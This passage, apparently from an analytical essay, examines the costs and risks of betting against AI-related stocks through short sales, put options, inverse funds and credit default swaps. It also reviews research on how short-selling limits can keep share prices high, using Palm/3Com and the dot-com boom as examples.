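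| Company | Business | Short interest | Lending fee per year | Days to cover | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | AI computing for rent | 23.7% | 0.47% | 1.7 | 20 October |
| Cipher Digital | Data centres | 21.8% | 0.50% | 1.7 | 20 October |
| TeraWulf | Data centres | 31.9% | 0.70% | 2.4 | 13 November |
| Recursion Pharmaceuticals | Drug discovery with AI | 27.0% | 0.84% | 5.1 | 20 October |
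| ChronoScale | AI computing for rent | 14.0% | 26.35% | 4.2 | 20 October |

Heavy short selling does not always make a stock expensive to borrow. Short sellers had sold almost a third of TeraWulf's float, and the fee was still only 70 cents a year on $100 of shares. The fee depends more on how many shares are available to borrow. ChronoScale has lower short interest than the other four, but its fee is at least thirty times higher. In December 2025, the data-centre developer Applied Digital announced that it would create ChronoScale by merging its cloud business into a small listed company, and that it expected to own about 97% of the combined company. This leaves few shares to borrow, which probably explains the fee. A trader who shorts ChronoScale for a year at 26.35% loses money unless the price falls by almost a quarter.

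Short interest in ChronoScale can also change quickly. It rose by 1.6 points in one day in mid-November (Hillerberg 2026, *Biggest short-interest movers, November 13, 2026*) and had been as high as 29.1% within the past year.

These percentages probably include hedging as well as bets against the companies. CoreWeave, Cipher and TeraWulf have all issued convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares. Funds often buy such bonds and short the shares to offset the risk that the share price falls, and those funds may have no opinion about AI. Hillerberg suspects that much of the short interest in Nvidia is hedging too. Short sellers of Nvidia do not seem to have foreseen its fall, since they reduced their positions slightly in the days before the first reports about Huang.

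Even so, the trend suggests that doubts about AI companies have grown. S&P Global (2025) found elevated short interest in several technology industries in November 2025. Hedgeweek reported that by the summer of 2026, short interest was close to its highest level since at least 2010 among the 500 largest American companies and had reached a record in a broader index of about 3,000 companies. Schwab's *Short Interest Monitor* (2026) reported one of the largest increases in early June for CoreWeave. In early November, short interest rose in 14 of 16 AI companies, including some whose share prices were rising (Equibles, *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*).

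On 24 September 2026, CoreWeave's shares cost $86.90. ORTEX News' *JP Morgan Upgrades CRWV* (2026) reports that JP Morgan expected them to reach $125, while Rothschild & Co expected them to fall to $54. A short seller would gain 38% if the shares fell to $54, minus a fee of about half a percent a year. But if the short seller had put down only the minimum deposit, the broker would ask for more money when the shares reached about $100, well below the price JP Morgan expected.

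Short sellers did better at first. CoreWeave fell 15.5% on one day in October, earning them about $806 million on paper, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave shorts collected $806 million in paper profit in a single day* (2026). So many short positions could also speed up a recovery, according to the same article. If the price starts to rise, some short sellers have to buy shares to close their positions, which raises the price further and forces out others in a short squeeze. CoreWeave's 1.7 days to cover make a prolonged squeeze less likely than in a company whose shares rarely trade, such as the French satellite operator Eutelsat, which had 24.9 days to cover in November.

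Betting against heavily shorted companies was profitable in the first part of 2026. Hedgeweek reports that the most shorted members of the broader index had fallen by 15% on average since January, while the rest had gained almost 21%. Short sellers of SpaceX, which plans to put data centres into orbit, had shorted nearly 29% of its float and were ahead by $4.8 billion, or 28%.

### Put options

A trader who buys a put option avoids both the borrowing and the margin calls. The standard way to estimate a fair price is the Black–Scholes formula. For a put on a share that pays no dividend,

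Put = K × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) − S × N(−d₁)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. S is the share price, K is the price at which the holder may sell, r is the interest rate and T is the number of years until the option expires. N(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The volatility, σ, is the yearly standard deviation of the share's return, and it is the only input that nobody can look up.

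The right to sell a $100 share at $100 for the next three years costs about $26 if the share's volatility is 50%, which is not unusual for a chipmaker, and the interest rate is 4%. Most options on exchanges expire within about three years, so this is close to the longest such bet an ordinary trader can make. If the share price stays the same, the option is worth $23 after one year, $17 after two, $9 when three months remain, and nothing at expiry. Traders call this loss time decay. The buyer makes a profit at expiry only if the share price is below $74. Three years of fees to borrow a share like CoreWeave's would be about $1.50, so the option buyer pays nearly $25 more than a short seller to limit the possible loss.

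Options that pay only after a very large fall are cheaper. In September 2025, Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, owned puts on five million shares of the software company Palantir, which traded at about $182. American institutions report such positions at the value of the shares, so newspapers reported a $912 million bet. Burry replied that the options had cost $9.2 million, or $1.84 a share, and gave the right to sell at $50 in 2027. He would profit at expiry only if the shares fell by almost three-quarters, although the options could gain value earlier if other traders became more worried.

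Puts become more expensive when traders expect more volatility. If they come to expect 80% instead of 50%, a one-year put on the $100 share goes from about $17 to $29 without any change in the share price. Expected volatility tends to rise after bad news, so puts are usually most expensive just when they are most appealing.

### Inverse funds

An inverse fund is a listed fund whose managers aim to deliver the opposite of an asset's return each day. Buyers need no margin account and cannot lose more than they invested. But the managers must reset the fund's position every day, so its return over a year can differ greatly from the opposite of the asset's return.

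Suppose a share rises 10% one day, from $100 to $110, and falls 10% the next, to $99. A fund that delivers the opposite of the share's daily return loses 10% and then gains 10%, so $100 invested in it also becomes $99. The fund loses money even though the share fell. In a fund that delivers minus two times the daily return, $100 becomes $80 and then $96.

These losses add up. If volatility is constant, a fund with a daily multiple of −1 grows over T years by a factor of about

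(S₀/S_T) × e^(−σ²T)

where S₀ is the asset's price at the start and S_T its price at the end. For a multiple of −2, the first part is squared and the exponent becomes −3σ²T. The table applies this to one year and a volatility of 50%, leaving out fees and interest.

| Share over the year | Short sale, per $100 of shares | Inverse fund (−1×) | Inverse fund (−2×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls 50% | +$50 | +56% | +89% |
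| falls 20% | +$20 | −3% | −26% |
| unchanged | $0 | −22% | −53% |
| rises 20% | −$20 | −35% | −67% |

A pessimist who correctly expects a 20% fall over the year loses money with either fund. The funds do best when a share falls quickly and steadily, so they suit someone with a view about the next week. A fund with a multiple of −2 on Nvidia would have lost about 63% on 23 November.

### Betting against lenders and business partners

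Many AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres. A pessimist can bet that a company will struggle to repay by buying a credit default swap, which works like insurance on the company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly percentage of the insured amount, and if the company defaults, the seller pays the buyer the value the bonds have lost.

The software company Oracle became the favourite target for these bets because it was borrowing to build data centres that OpenAI would use. In early December 2025, five-year insurance against an Oracle default cost about 1.25% of the insured debt a year, the most since 2009 and roughly three times the price in September. Insuring $10 million of debt cost about $125,000 a year. If Oracle defaulted and its bonds were worth 40 cents on the dollar, the buyer of the insurance would receive $6 million. The price suggests a yearly default risk of about 2% (1.25%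 divided by the 60% loss), before allowing for any extra reward that sellers demand.

Buyers can profit without a default. Someone who had bought that protection for 0.4% a year could have sold it in December for a gain of roughly $370,000, because another buyer would have paid 0.85 percentage points more for each remaining year. That is a good return on a few months of payments at $40,000 a year. But only institutions can readily buy these contracts, and they have to post collateral when the price moves against them.

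The swaps also pay off only when trouble threatens the lenders. Oracle's shares lost about 40% between their September peak and mid-December 2025, but the company kept paying its debts. Someone who thinks an AI company is worth half its market price but will survive can expect little from a credit default swap.

Pessimists about a private company can't short its shares, so some short its partners. Microsoft, for instance, said in October 2025 that it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth some $135 billion, when Microsoft was worth about $4 trillion. If OpenAI had become worthless, Microsoft would have lost about 3% of its value directly, although it would also have lost a large customer. A trader who had shorted $100 of Microsoft would have gained about $3 from that direct loss, and the stock can move that much in an ordinary week. To match the gain from shorting $100 of OpenAI, the trader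 would need to short about $3,000 of Microsoft and put up the margin for it.

Oracle and CoreWeave depend more on OpenAI's spending, so their shares react more strongly to bad news about it. But the shares also react to interest rates, construction delays and the companies' own debts. A pessimist could be right about OpenAI and still lose money betting against Oracle because Oracle found a better customer.

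### What happened to three well-known bears

In the autumn of 2025 Michael Burry's company, Scion Asset Management, owned puts on Palantir and on a million Nvidia shares, which traded at about $187 each at the end of September. He ended Scion's registration with the regulator that November and stopped managing other people's money. He told investors in a letter that his view of what shares were worth had been out of step with the market for some time. He then began to publish his trades and arguments online. Clients could no longer force him out of a position, a risk that funds face in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

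On 13 October 2026 Nvidia closed at $226.32, about 21% above its price when Scion reported the puts. Reports about Jensen Huang, its chief executive, and his resignation followed. On 12 November Burry said his main concern about Nvidia was how the AI boom is financed, rather than Huang (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Says Nvidia’s Biggest Problem Isn’t Jensen Huang*). By the next day he was also urging shareholders to sell because Huang's departure could damage the relationships behind Nvidia's growth, according to Ishtiaque (2026), *Michael Burry Says 'Get Out' of Nvidia Stock*.

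A week later, on Friday 20 November, Burry sold three-quarters of his Nvidia puts, half while the share was falling and a quarter after news that the American securities regulator was examining possible problems with Nvidia's accounts. He also bought some long-dated calls that would pay off if Nvidia rose steeply. Nvidia rose by 31% on the next trading day. He kept half of his puts on the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, and these expire in April 2027. 财联社 reports that he had meant to keep half of his puts on a fund of semiconductor companies too, but volatility had made them so expensive that he sold them all.

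Burry avoided most of the rebound through discipline and luck, since he could not have known that Huang would return on Monday. After the announcement, he called Nvidia weaker than he had thought and too dependent on one man. How much he made from Nvidia over the whole period depends on what he paid for each batch of options. The fall came more from a scandal about a chief executive than from the financing problems he had warned about, so it is weak evidence of whether he was right about AI.

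Jim Chanos, who predicted the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, has had less success with data centres. In the summer of 2022 he announced a bet against companies that rent out data-centre buildings, because he expected the big cloud companies to build their own. Shares in Digital Realty, one of the largest, fell by about a third over the following year, then more than doubled by late 2024 as demand for AI computing grew. His firm, once the world's largest specialist in short selling, closed to outside investors in 2023 after clients withdrew their money, according to The Economist's *AI bubble fears in focus*.

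In an interview for that article in late 2025, Chanos compared the mood to the internet boom but would not say for certain that AI shares were in a bubble, because bubbles are clear only in hindsight. He recalled that share prices started to fall in March 2000 for no obvious reason, while telecoms companies' orders kept growing for several more quarters. If AI follows the same pattern, a pessimist who waits for bad news about the business will bet against the shares only after they have started to fall. Andrew Left, another short seller, thought that he and his colleagues could still profit at that point, "but only after missing the first 15-20 per cent".

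The same article describes legal risks that can add to the cost of short selling. American prosecutors opened a wide investigation of short sellers in 2021. They searched the firm of Carson Block, who then expanded into other kinds of investing, and charged Left with 17 counts of securities fraud. Short sellers who publish their research can make prices correct sooner, as Ljungqvist and Qian found, but they now also have to consider their legal bills.

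Steve Eisman, who made his name by betting against mortgages before 2008, is one of the best-known critics of the AI boom. The Information's *Why Wall Street's Big, Bad Bears Aren't Ready to Bet Against AI* uses him as an example of a pessimist who has not bet against it. This is a reasonable choice for someone unsure about the timing, because it avoids option premiums and margin calls, but it means his pessimism affects prices only through his not buying.

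### Which bearish views are cheap to trade

The cost depends mostly on whether the pessimist knows when the price will fall. The table shows the profit from betting against a share that stays at $100 and then suddenly falls to $70, either by selling it short for a fee of 0.5% a year or by buying puts that let the holder sell at $100. The assumptions are the same as before. A pessimist who waits nine years buys three three-year puts, one after another.

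| When the fall comes | Profit from puts | Profit from a short sale | 
|---|---|---|
| after three months | $21 | $30 |
| after three years | $4 | $28.50 |
| after nine years | −$49 | $25.50 |

The short sale looks better in every row because in each one the price never rises before it falls. A trader who wants to be safe from a doubling still has to keep $160 aside for up to nine years, and over that time the $25.50 gain is a return of under 2% a year on top of interest. A patient pessimist therefore has to choose between a put that expires too early and a short position that ties up a lot of money.

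It is cheap to bet that Nvidia or CoreWeave will fall within a few months. Their shares are easy to borrow, and options are available at many strike prices. Investors can also easily bet against the whole sector, as Burry did with a semiconductor fund. It is expensive to bet that such companies will be worth much less at some point in the next ten years, although that prediction may be easier to get right.

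Betting against companies with a small float, such as ChronoScale, is also expensive, and betting against unlisted companies is hard. Some of the most extreme AI valuations may belong to these two groups, and pessimists can do little except decline to buy their shares.

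## Does the difficulty of betting against shares push their prices up?

A share can become overpriced when it is hard to bet against. The evidence for this is strong for companies with few tradable shares and weak for large ones. Anyone with money can buy a share they think is too cheap, but an investor who thinks a share is too expensive and doesn't already own it has to borrow one to bet against it, and most investors never do.

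### A price set by the most optimistic fifth

The economist Edward Miller made the basic argument in 1977, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*. Suppose an AI company has issued 200 shares, and 1,000 investors disagree about what a share is worth. Their estimates are spread evenly from $50 to $150, so the average is $100. Each investor can buy one share, and nobody can sell short. At $100, 500 people want a share, so the price rises to $130, where only 200 people still want one.

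The other 800 investors do not affect the price. If the most pessimistic 500 discovered that the company was a fraud and cut their estimates to zero, the price would stay at $130. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarises Miller's point: a price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority.

If m is the average estimate, w is the distance from the average to the highest estimate, and s is the number of shares per investor, the price in this example is

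P = m + w × (1 − 2s)

With m = 100, w = 50 and s = 0.2, the price is $130. If the estimates ranged from $20 to $180, the average would still be $100, but the greater disagreement would raise the price to $148. With the original range of estimates, the price would be $100 if the company issued 500 shares and $70 if it issued 800, because some pessimists would have to own them. The premium exists only if fewer than half of the potential investors can own a share.

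Short sellers lower the price by adding to the number of shares that optimists have to hold. When a trader borrows a share from one optimist and sells it to another, both optimists count as owners. The table shows what happens if some investors who think the share is overpriced each sell one share short.

| Proportion of these investors who sell short | Shares sold short | Price |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | $130 |
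| 2% | 16 | $128 |
| 30% | 185 | $112 |
| 60% | 300 | $100 |
| all | 400 | $90 |

In the last row, the price is below the average estimate because each investor will take only one share, and all 200 shares the company issued still need owners.

The rows for 2% and 30% come from research on American mutual funds, cited in Lamont and Thaler's *Can the Market Add and Subtract* (2003). About 30% of the funds were allowed to sell short, and 2% did. If ordinary investors behaved like those funds, short selling would remove less than $2 of the $30 premium.

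Miller also described the kinds of company whose shares would be overpriced. Lamont and Thaler note that these include newly listed companies with a short history and an exciting product, about which opinions differ most. Many AI companies fit this description.

### Paying for the chance to resell

In Miller's example, the most optimistic investors still think the share is worth at least what they pay for it. Harrison and Kreps showed in 1978 that the price can be higher than anyone's estimate, because buyers know they can later sell to someone who has become more optimistic than they are.

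Suppose an AI company will publish its sales figures in a year and pay out its full value to shareholders a year after that. All investors agree that good and weak sales are equally likely, but they disagree about how much the figures will reveal about the company's value. Group A thinks they will reveal a lot, so it would value a share at $160 after good figures and $40 after weak ones. Group B thinks one year's sales reveal little, so it would value the share at $120 or $80. Both groups therefore expect a share to pay $100 on average.

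If nobody can sell short and each group has enough money to buy all the shares, group A will own them after good figures and pay $160, and group B will own them after weak figures and pay $80. Someone who buys now can sell for $120 on average, so the price today is $120, ignoring interest. All investors know that this is more than the company will pay out on average, but it still makes sense for each of them to buy at $120.

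Free short selling would remove the premium. After good figures, group B would sell short to group A, and if the two groups bet equally heavily, the price would settle halfway between their estimates, at $140. After weak figures it would settle at $60, making the average of the two prices $100.

Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, explained where the changing disagreements might come from. In their model, two groups watch the same information about a company, but each trusts its own favourite source too much. Which group is more optimistic changes over time, and the shares change hands each time it does. This produces a bubble with heavy trading and large price swings. A small tax on each trade would greatly reduce the trading but barely shrink the bubble.

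Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, calculated that about 15% of the publicly held shares of internet companies changed hands every day before the dot-com peak, so buyers kept them for seven trading days on average. Someone who plans to keep a share for a week has little reason to care what the company will earn in ten years. Cochrane (2002), in *Stocks as Money*, found that high prices in technology shares during the boom went together with heavy trading, large price swings, a small supply of shares, wide disagreement and limits on short selling.

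### Buyers who allow for the missing pessimists

Miller's optimists can see that they own a share most other people do not want, and they know that the pessimists cannot bet against it, but they ignore both facts. A rational buyer would take them into account and offer less.

Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, modelled a market in which some traders know what a share is worth and the rest know that bad news may be missing from its price. In this model, limits on short selling make prices slower to reflect private information, especially bad news, but do not make them too high on average, because the uninformed traders allow for the missing news.

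Suppose a share is worth either $130 or $70, with equal probability, so it trades at $100. Each day there is a 50% chance that an investor who knows the true value comes to the market. If the share is worth $130, this investor buys. If it is worth $70, the investor would like to sell, but only one in five such investors owns a share or can borrow one. The chance of a day without trading is therefore 50% if the share is worth $130 and 90% if it is worth $70. After one such day, the other traders work out that the chance that the share is worth $70 has risen to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, and the price falls to about $91.

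The pessimists in this example have affected the price without trading. If the true value is $70, the price after one day will average about $89, compared with $85 if everyone could sell short, because the short-selling limits delay its adjustment. But the price is not biased upwards. If the true value is $130, the price after one day will average about $111, and the average across the two cases is $100.

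Limits on short selling therefore make shares overpriced, as Miller described, only if too few buyers allow for the pessimists who are kept out of the market. Diamond and Verrecchia assume that enough buyers do, so in their model shares are fairly priced on average. Returns on actual shares give some idea of which case is more common.

### What happened to shares that were hard to short

If Miller is right, shares that are hard to short and that investors disagree about should do badly later, when the disagreement fades or more shares reach the market. If buyers take into account that pessimists are missing from the market, these shares should do about as well as others.

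Nagel (2005), in *Short Sales, Institutional Investors and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, sorted American shares into five groups by the proportion that institutions owned, after allowing for company size. Shares with few institutional owners are usually harder to short because they have few potential lenders. They also have few professional owners who could sell if they became pessimistic. Other research had found that some kinds of shares do badly on average, such as those that are expensive compared with the company's assets and those on which analysts' forecasts differ widely. Nagel found that these poor returns came mostly from companies with few institutional owners, whose share prices also reacted too little to bad news about profits and too much to good news.

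Nagel's result about news fits Miller's theory better than Diamond and Verrecchia's model, in which prices can react slowly to bad news but do not overreact to good news.

Stambaugh, Yu and Yuan (2015), in *Arbitrage Asymmetry and the Idiosyncratic Volatility Puzzle*, tested why overpricing lasts longer than underpricing. They combined 11 known patterns in share returns into a single score for how overpriced each American share looked, then compared shares whose prices swing a lot for reasons unrelated to the wider market with calmer ones. Such swings make it risky to trade against a wrong price in either direction, so both overpricing and underpricing should be greater in volatile shares. Volatile shares earned more than calmer ones afterwards if they had looked underpriced, and less if they had looked overpriced. The second effect was stronger, especially for shares that were hard to short.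 The simplest explanation is that fewer investors short overpriced shares than buy underpriced ones.

Neither study measured directly what a share was worth, so the joint-hypothesis problem remains. But the usual alternative explanation, that differences in returns are a reward for risk, does not fit well, because volatile and disputed shares ought to be riskier and so should have earned investors more.

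Disagreement among investors does not seem to be enough on its own to push share prices up. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006), in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, noted that earlier tests had looked at either disagreement or limits on short selling, although Miller's argument requires both. They found overvaluation in shares that had both, but no systematic overvaluation in shares that had only one. This matters for AI because investors disagree about nearly all AI companies but can easily borrow the shares of most large ones to sell short.

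### Palm and 3Com

In the clearest example of overpricing, nobody had to estimate what a company was worth. In March 2000 the network equipment maker 3Com sold the public 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. It kept the other 95% and announced that it would give those shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year. Shareholders would receive about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned.

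Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day of trading. The Palm shares that came with one 3Com share were therefore worth

1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97

A 3Com share should have cost at least that much, since 3Com also had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities. But it closed at $81.81, after falling 21% that day. The value that the two prices implied for everything 3Com owned apart from Palm, which Lamont and Thaler call the stub, was

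$81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16

For the whole company, this came to about minus $22 billion. Newspapers wrote about it the next day, but the stub stayed negative for more than two months.

A trader could in theory have bought one 3Com share, sold 1.525 Palm shares short and collected $63. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the trader could have returned them to the lender and kept a share in the rest of 3Com for nothing. The trader needed no view on what Palm was worth. There was a small risk that 3Com would change its mind about handing out the shares, as the media company Viacom did with the video rental chain Blockbuster.

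Few traders could borrow Palm shares. Only 5% of the company was available to trade, and the brokers and institutions that controlled much of that float generally agreed not to lend their shares immediately after the listing. Short interest rose from 19% of the float in the first month to 45% in the second, and reached 148% in July. Short interest can exceed 100% because someone who buys a share from a short seller can lend it out again. As short sellers added to the supply of Palm shares, the value of the stub rose, as one would expect from Miller's argument.

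The prices of options show how hard Palm was to short. A trader who buys a put and sells a call, both at the same strike price and expiring on the same day, gains when the share falls and loses when it rises, just like a short seller. Traders call this combination a synthetic short. When shares are easy to borrow, it raises almost the same amount of money as an ordinary short sale. On 17 March 2000, Palm traded at $55.25. Selling a November call with a strike price of $55 brought in $10, and the matching put cost $23.63. A trader could also borrow $52.75 and repay it with the $55 that the options would bring in November:

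$10 − $23.63 + $52.75 = $39.12

The eight-month synthetic short on Palm raised 29% less than the share price, so traders must have considered shorting the shares for that long extremely costly or impossible. The gap for a two-month synthetic short was 14%. The lending fee alone can't explain gaps this large, since the highest fee on record for Palm was 35% a year. Traders were probably also worried about recalls, margin calls and failing to find any shares.

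Lamont and Thaler also used the price of a six-month synthetic short on the same day to value 3Com without its Palm shares. They got about $1.56 a share, instead of the minus $16.26 implied by the share prices of 3Com and Palm. 3Com's shareholders and options traders roughly agreed on what Palm was worth, while Palm's own shareholders valued it more highly.

The high fees for lending Palm shares could have justified their price only for owners who lent them out. Traders who borrowed the shares sold them to other buyers, so there was always an owner at the end of the chain who was not lending. At the peak, such owners held about $2.5 billion of Palm shares, which they could have got more cheaply by buying 3Com. *Asset price bubbles under model uncertainty and short-sale constraints* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) proves that in a market without short selling, an asset with a fixed end date cannot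 have a bubble if nobody pays more for it than for a portfolio that pays at least as much. Palm did not meet this condition, because its shareholders were paying more than they would have paid to get the same shares through 3Com.

There were other cases like Palm's. Lamont and Thaler found 18 companies between 1996 and 2000 that sold part of a subsidiary and promised to hand the rest to their shareholders. In six of them the stub was clearly negative, and all six subsidiaries were technology companies. Buying the parent and shorting an equal amount of the subsidiary would have returned 30% on average by the time the handover was announced, if the trader could have borrowed the shares. Lamont and Thaler suspected that uninformed individual investors were responsible, since institutions owned less of the subsidiaries than of their parents. But *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble* (2011), by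 Griffin and colleagues, reports that institutions were net buyers of the six subsidiaries and so also helped to keep the prices up.

### Did short-selling limits cause the dot-com boom?

Six subsidiaries make up a tiny part of the stock market, but Ofek and Richardson (2003) argued in *DotCom Mania* that the difficulty of betting against shares also explains the boom as a whole. Internet shares returned over 1,000% in the two years to February 2000 and had lost all of that gain by the end of the year.

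Ofek and Richardson compared internet companies with the rest of the market in February 2000. Short sellers had sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies, and paid about one percentage point more a year to borrow internet shares. Almost half of the internet companies had shares in the most expensive tenth to borrow. Options prices also suggested that traders had trouble shorting. For 36% of the option pairs on internet shares, the share price was higher than the price of an equivalent position built from options, even after trading costs, compared with 24% for other companies.

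They also found signs that optimists set the prices. Institutions owned 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% of the typical company in other industries. When internet companies listed on the stock exchange, those with few large trades on the first day typically rose by 125%, while the others rose by 27%. Having few large trades suggests that individual investors were doing most of the buying.

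The lock-ups gave Ofek and Richardson a more direct test. Insiders who agree not to sell for six months after a listing are the most constrained pessimists, because they cannot sell even the shares they own. About four insiders per company sold each month after the lock-ups ended, compared with fewer than one before. The shares lost 4% more than other internet shares in the five days up to the end of the lock-up. Before the market turned, they also did about 26% worse in the six months after the lock-up ended than in the six months before. Ofek and Richardson concluded that a wave of lock-ups ending in early 2000 brought enough sceptical sellers into the market to burst the bubble.

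In *Options and the Bubble* (2006), Battalio and Schultz questioned whether short selling had been difficult at all. They studied minute-by-minute data on options on 14 internet companies and 35 others from the end of January to early June 2000. A synthetic short on the internet shares raised 99.6% as much as an ordinary short sale, and 99.4% even for shares that were hard to borrow. A trader could have used a handful of these options to build a bet that closely followed an index of 50 internet companies, for about 0.2% more than selling the shares short directly.

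They also explained the strange options prices that Ofek and Richardson had found. Ofek and Richardson had used closing prices, but the options market closed two minutes after the stock market, and the last trade in a share could be much older. Market makers also did not have to honour their closing quotes. When prices were taken from the same moment and only tradable quotes were used, gaps between option and share prices that a trader could have profited from appeared in only 1% of cases for internet companies, less often than for other companies. Before these corrections, almost half of the gaps would have required a trader to buy the share, so difficulty in shorting cannot explain them.

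Other research on borrowing costs supports Battalio and Schultz. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Christopher Geczy, David Musto and Adam Reed tested the theory that a shortage of short selling had kept dot-com prices high. Using a large bank's lending records from 1998 and 1999, they found that investors could short a broad range of dot-com shares for a little over 1% a year, which is very little compared with how far prices later fell.

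Schultz also challenged the claim about lock-ups. Internet shares lost 58% of their value between 10 March and 17 April 2000. Shares in companies whose lock-ups were still in force did even worse than those whose lock-ups had ended, although their supply had not increased. The published version, Schultz (2008), attributes most of the fall to poor returns across the market, particularly for growth shares. Schultz did confirm that individual internet companies' shares lost about 6% to 7% in the days before their own lock-ups ended. The dates were public months in advance, so a drop that large suggests that buyers had not fully allowed for the shareholders who could not yet sell, and that short sellers had not pushed prices down enough to make up for this.

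Battalio and Schultz make the stronger case about the sector as a whole. Their price data are much more accurate, and a pessimist about the internet could have used the options they studied. But their 14 internet companies were among those with the most heavily traded options, and only two of them ever had shares that were hard to borrow. Ofek and Richardson's sample contained hundreds of smaller and newer companies, many without options data. Short-selling limits can therefore explain prices like Palm's, and perhaps those of many small internet companies, but not the price of a company like Amazon.

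This does not explain why so few pessimists used the cheap ways of betting against the large companies. Battalio and Schultz suggest that overpricing was far less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight. Fear that prices would rise further is another good explanation, and hedge funds that owned technology shares and sold them near the top apparently preferred profiting from the boom to betting against it. In Miller's example, the price is $130 whether pessimists cannot sell short or are afraid to. Lending fees and options prices can show that shares are hard to borrow, but detecting fear among short sellers requires other evidence.

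### Which AI companies should be overpriced for this reason?

The fee for borrowing a share gives a rough limit on how much overpricing that fee can sustain. CoreWeave shares cost 0.47% a year to borrow in October 2026. At that rate, a five-year bet against them would cost a little over 2% of their price in fees. If the shares were overpriced by much more than that, the fee would not be what kept short sellers away. ChronoScale's fee of about 26% a year could sustain far more overpricing.

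The effect should be close to nil for Nvidia, Microsoft and the other largest companies. Their shares are cheap to borrow, and many options are traded on them. The companies are also too large for a small group of enthusiasts to hold all the shares. Index funds, pension funds and most ordinary portfolios hold them, so many moderate and sceptical investors can lower the price by selling shares they already own. This is the case in Miller's example where the company issues 500 shares or more. If Nvidia is overpriced, the more likely causes are widespread optimism and the risks of betting against it.

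Shares in CoreWeave, TeraWulf and other data-centre companies probably trade at a small premium. Investors disagree strongly about these companies, but short sellers have already borrowed and sold between a fifth and a third of the float at low fees. In the example with 200 shares, short interest of 30% would lower the price only from $130 to $124. Heavy short interest therefore does not guarantee that a price reflects the pessimists' views, though this does not prove that CoreWeave is overpriced.

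The premium should be largest for newly listed AI companies that sell only a small part of their shares, especially in the months before options become available and insiders can sell, because many people who would sell cannot yet do so. ChronoScale has the same structure as Palm, with a parent company that expected to own almost all of it.

Unlisted companies such as OpenAI are the most extreme case, because nobody can short them. The shares in a funding round go to the few investors willing to pay the most, and the rest of the market cannot influence the price. Wang and Chen found bubble-like pricing mainly in highly valued private developers of AI models, in software companies with thin profits and in speculative data-centre projects, while the largest listed suppliers had real profits to support their prices. Limits on short selling would produce roughly this pattern, though young companies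 with uncertain profits would be hard to value even if everyone could bet against them.

Two things should reduce the premium on private companies. Professional investors know that they have outbid everyone else, and the good ones allow for it, as traders do in Diamond and Verrecchia's model. Private shares are also harder to resell, so buyers have less reason to pay extra in the hope of selling to someone more optimistic. If the premium is large anyway, it should start to disappear after these companies list, as lock-ups end and shares become available to borrow. Lock-up expiry dates are known in advance, so if prices then fell by the 6% to 7% that Schultz found for internet shares, that would be good evidence that they had not reflected pessimists' views.

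## Can optimists trade on their views more safely than pessimists?

Optimists can trade more safely than pessimists as long as they use only their own money. Unlike a short seller, someone who buys an AI company's shares outright pays no lending fee, never faces a margin call and can lose no more than the purchase price.

The difference matters most in an industry where a few companies may do extremely well and the rest may fail. Suppose an optimist puts $10 into each of ten AI companies. Nine go bankrupt and the tenth rises to fifteen times its price, so the optimist's $100 becomes $150. A pessimist who shorts $10 of each company makes $90 on the nine that fail but loses $140 on the tenth.

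Investors who use only their own money can't bet more than they have, however confident they are. An investor with $1 million who is sure that a share is worth five times its price can buy at most $1 million of it, the same as a mildly hopeful investor with the same savings. The obvious way to bet more is to borrow, but borrowing brings back most of the dangers that short sellers face.

### What changes when the optimist borrows

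Suppose a trader with $100 borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, which is leverage of four times. If the share price falls 25%, the trader loses the entire $100. In general, a fall of 1/L wipes out a trader who owns shares worth L times their own money.

The lender acts sooner than that. If it wants the trader's stake to stay above a fraction m of the shares' value, the margin call comes after a fall of

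(1 − mL) / (L × (1 − m))

Large funds negotiate the maintenance margin, m, with their banks. If m is 15%, a trader with 4x leverage gets a margin call after a fall of about 12%, and one with 2x leverage after a fall of about 41%.

Borrowers often have to sell when prices are falling. If the shares in the example drop by 10%, the trader has $360 of shares and $60 of their own money, which is leverage of six times. To get back to four times, the trader has to sell $120 of shares, a third of the holding.

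Call options are another way to bet on more shares than one's own money could buy. If a share costs $100, its volatility is 50% and the interest rate is 4%, the right to buy it for $100 in a year costs about $21. A trader with $100 can therefore buy calls on 4.7 shares. The table shows what $100 becomes after a year, assuming the lender sells everything at the first margin call.

| Share over the year | Shares bought outright | $400 of shares, $300 borrowed | One-year calls |
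|---|---|---|---|
| rises steadily by 50% | $150 | $288 | $234 |
| falls 30%, then ends 50% up | $150 | $53 at most | $234 |
| barely moves | $100 | $88 | $0 |
| falls 30% and stays there | $70 | $53 at most | $0 |

Borrowing gives the best result only if the share rises without a large fall on the way.

### A fund built on a forecast

The most prominent optimist to borrow heavily was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that artificial general intelligence could arrive within years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called AI "an industrial process" that would need giant clusters of chips, new power plants and, before long, new chip factories. This form of optimism about AI transformation is unusually easy to trade on, because many of the suppliers are publicly traded and earn money long before any transformation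 arrives.

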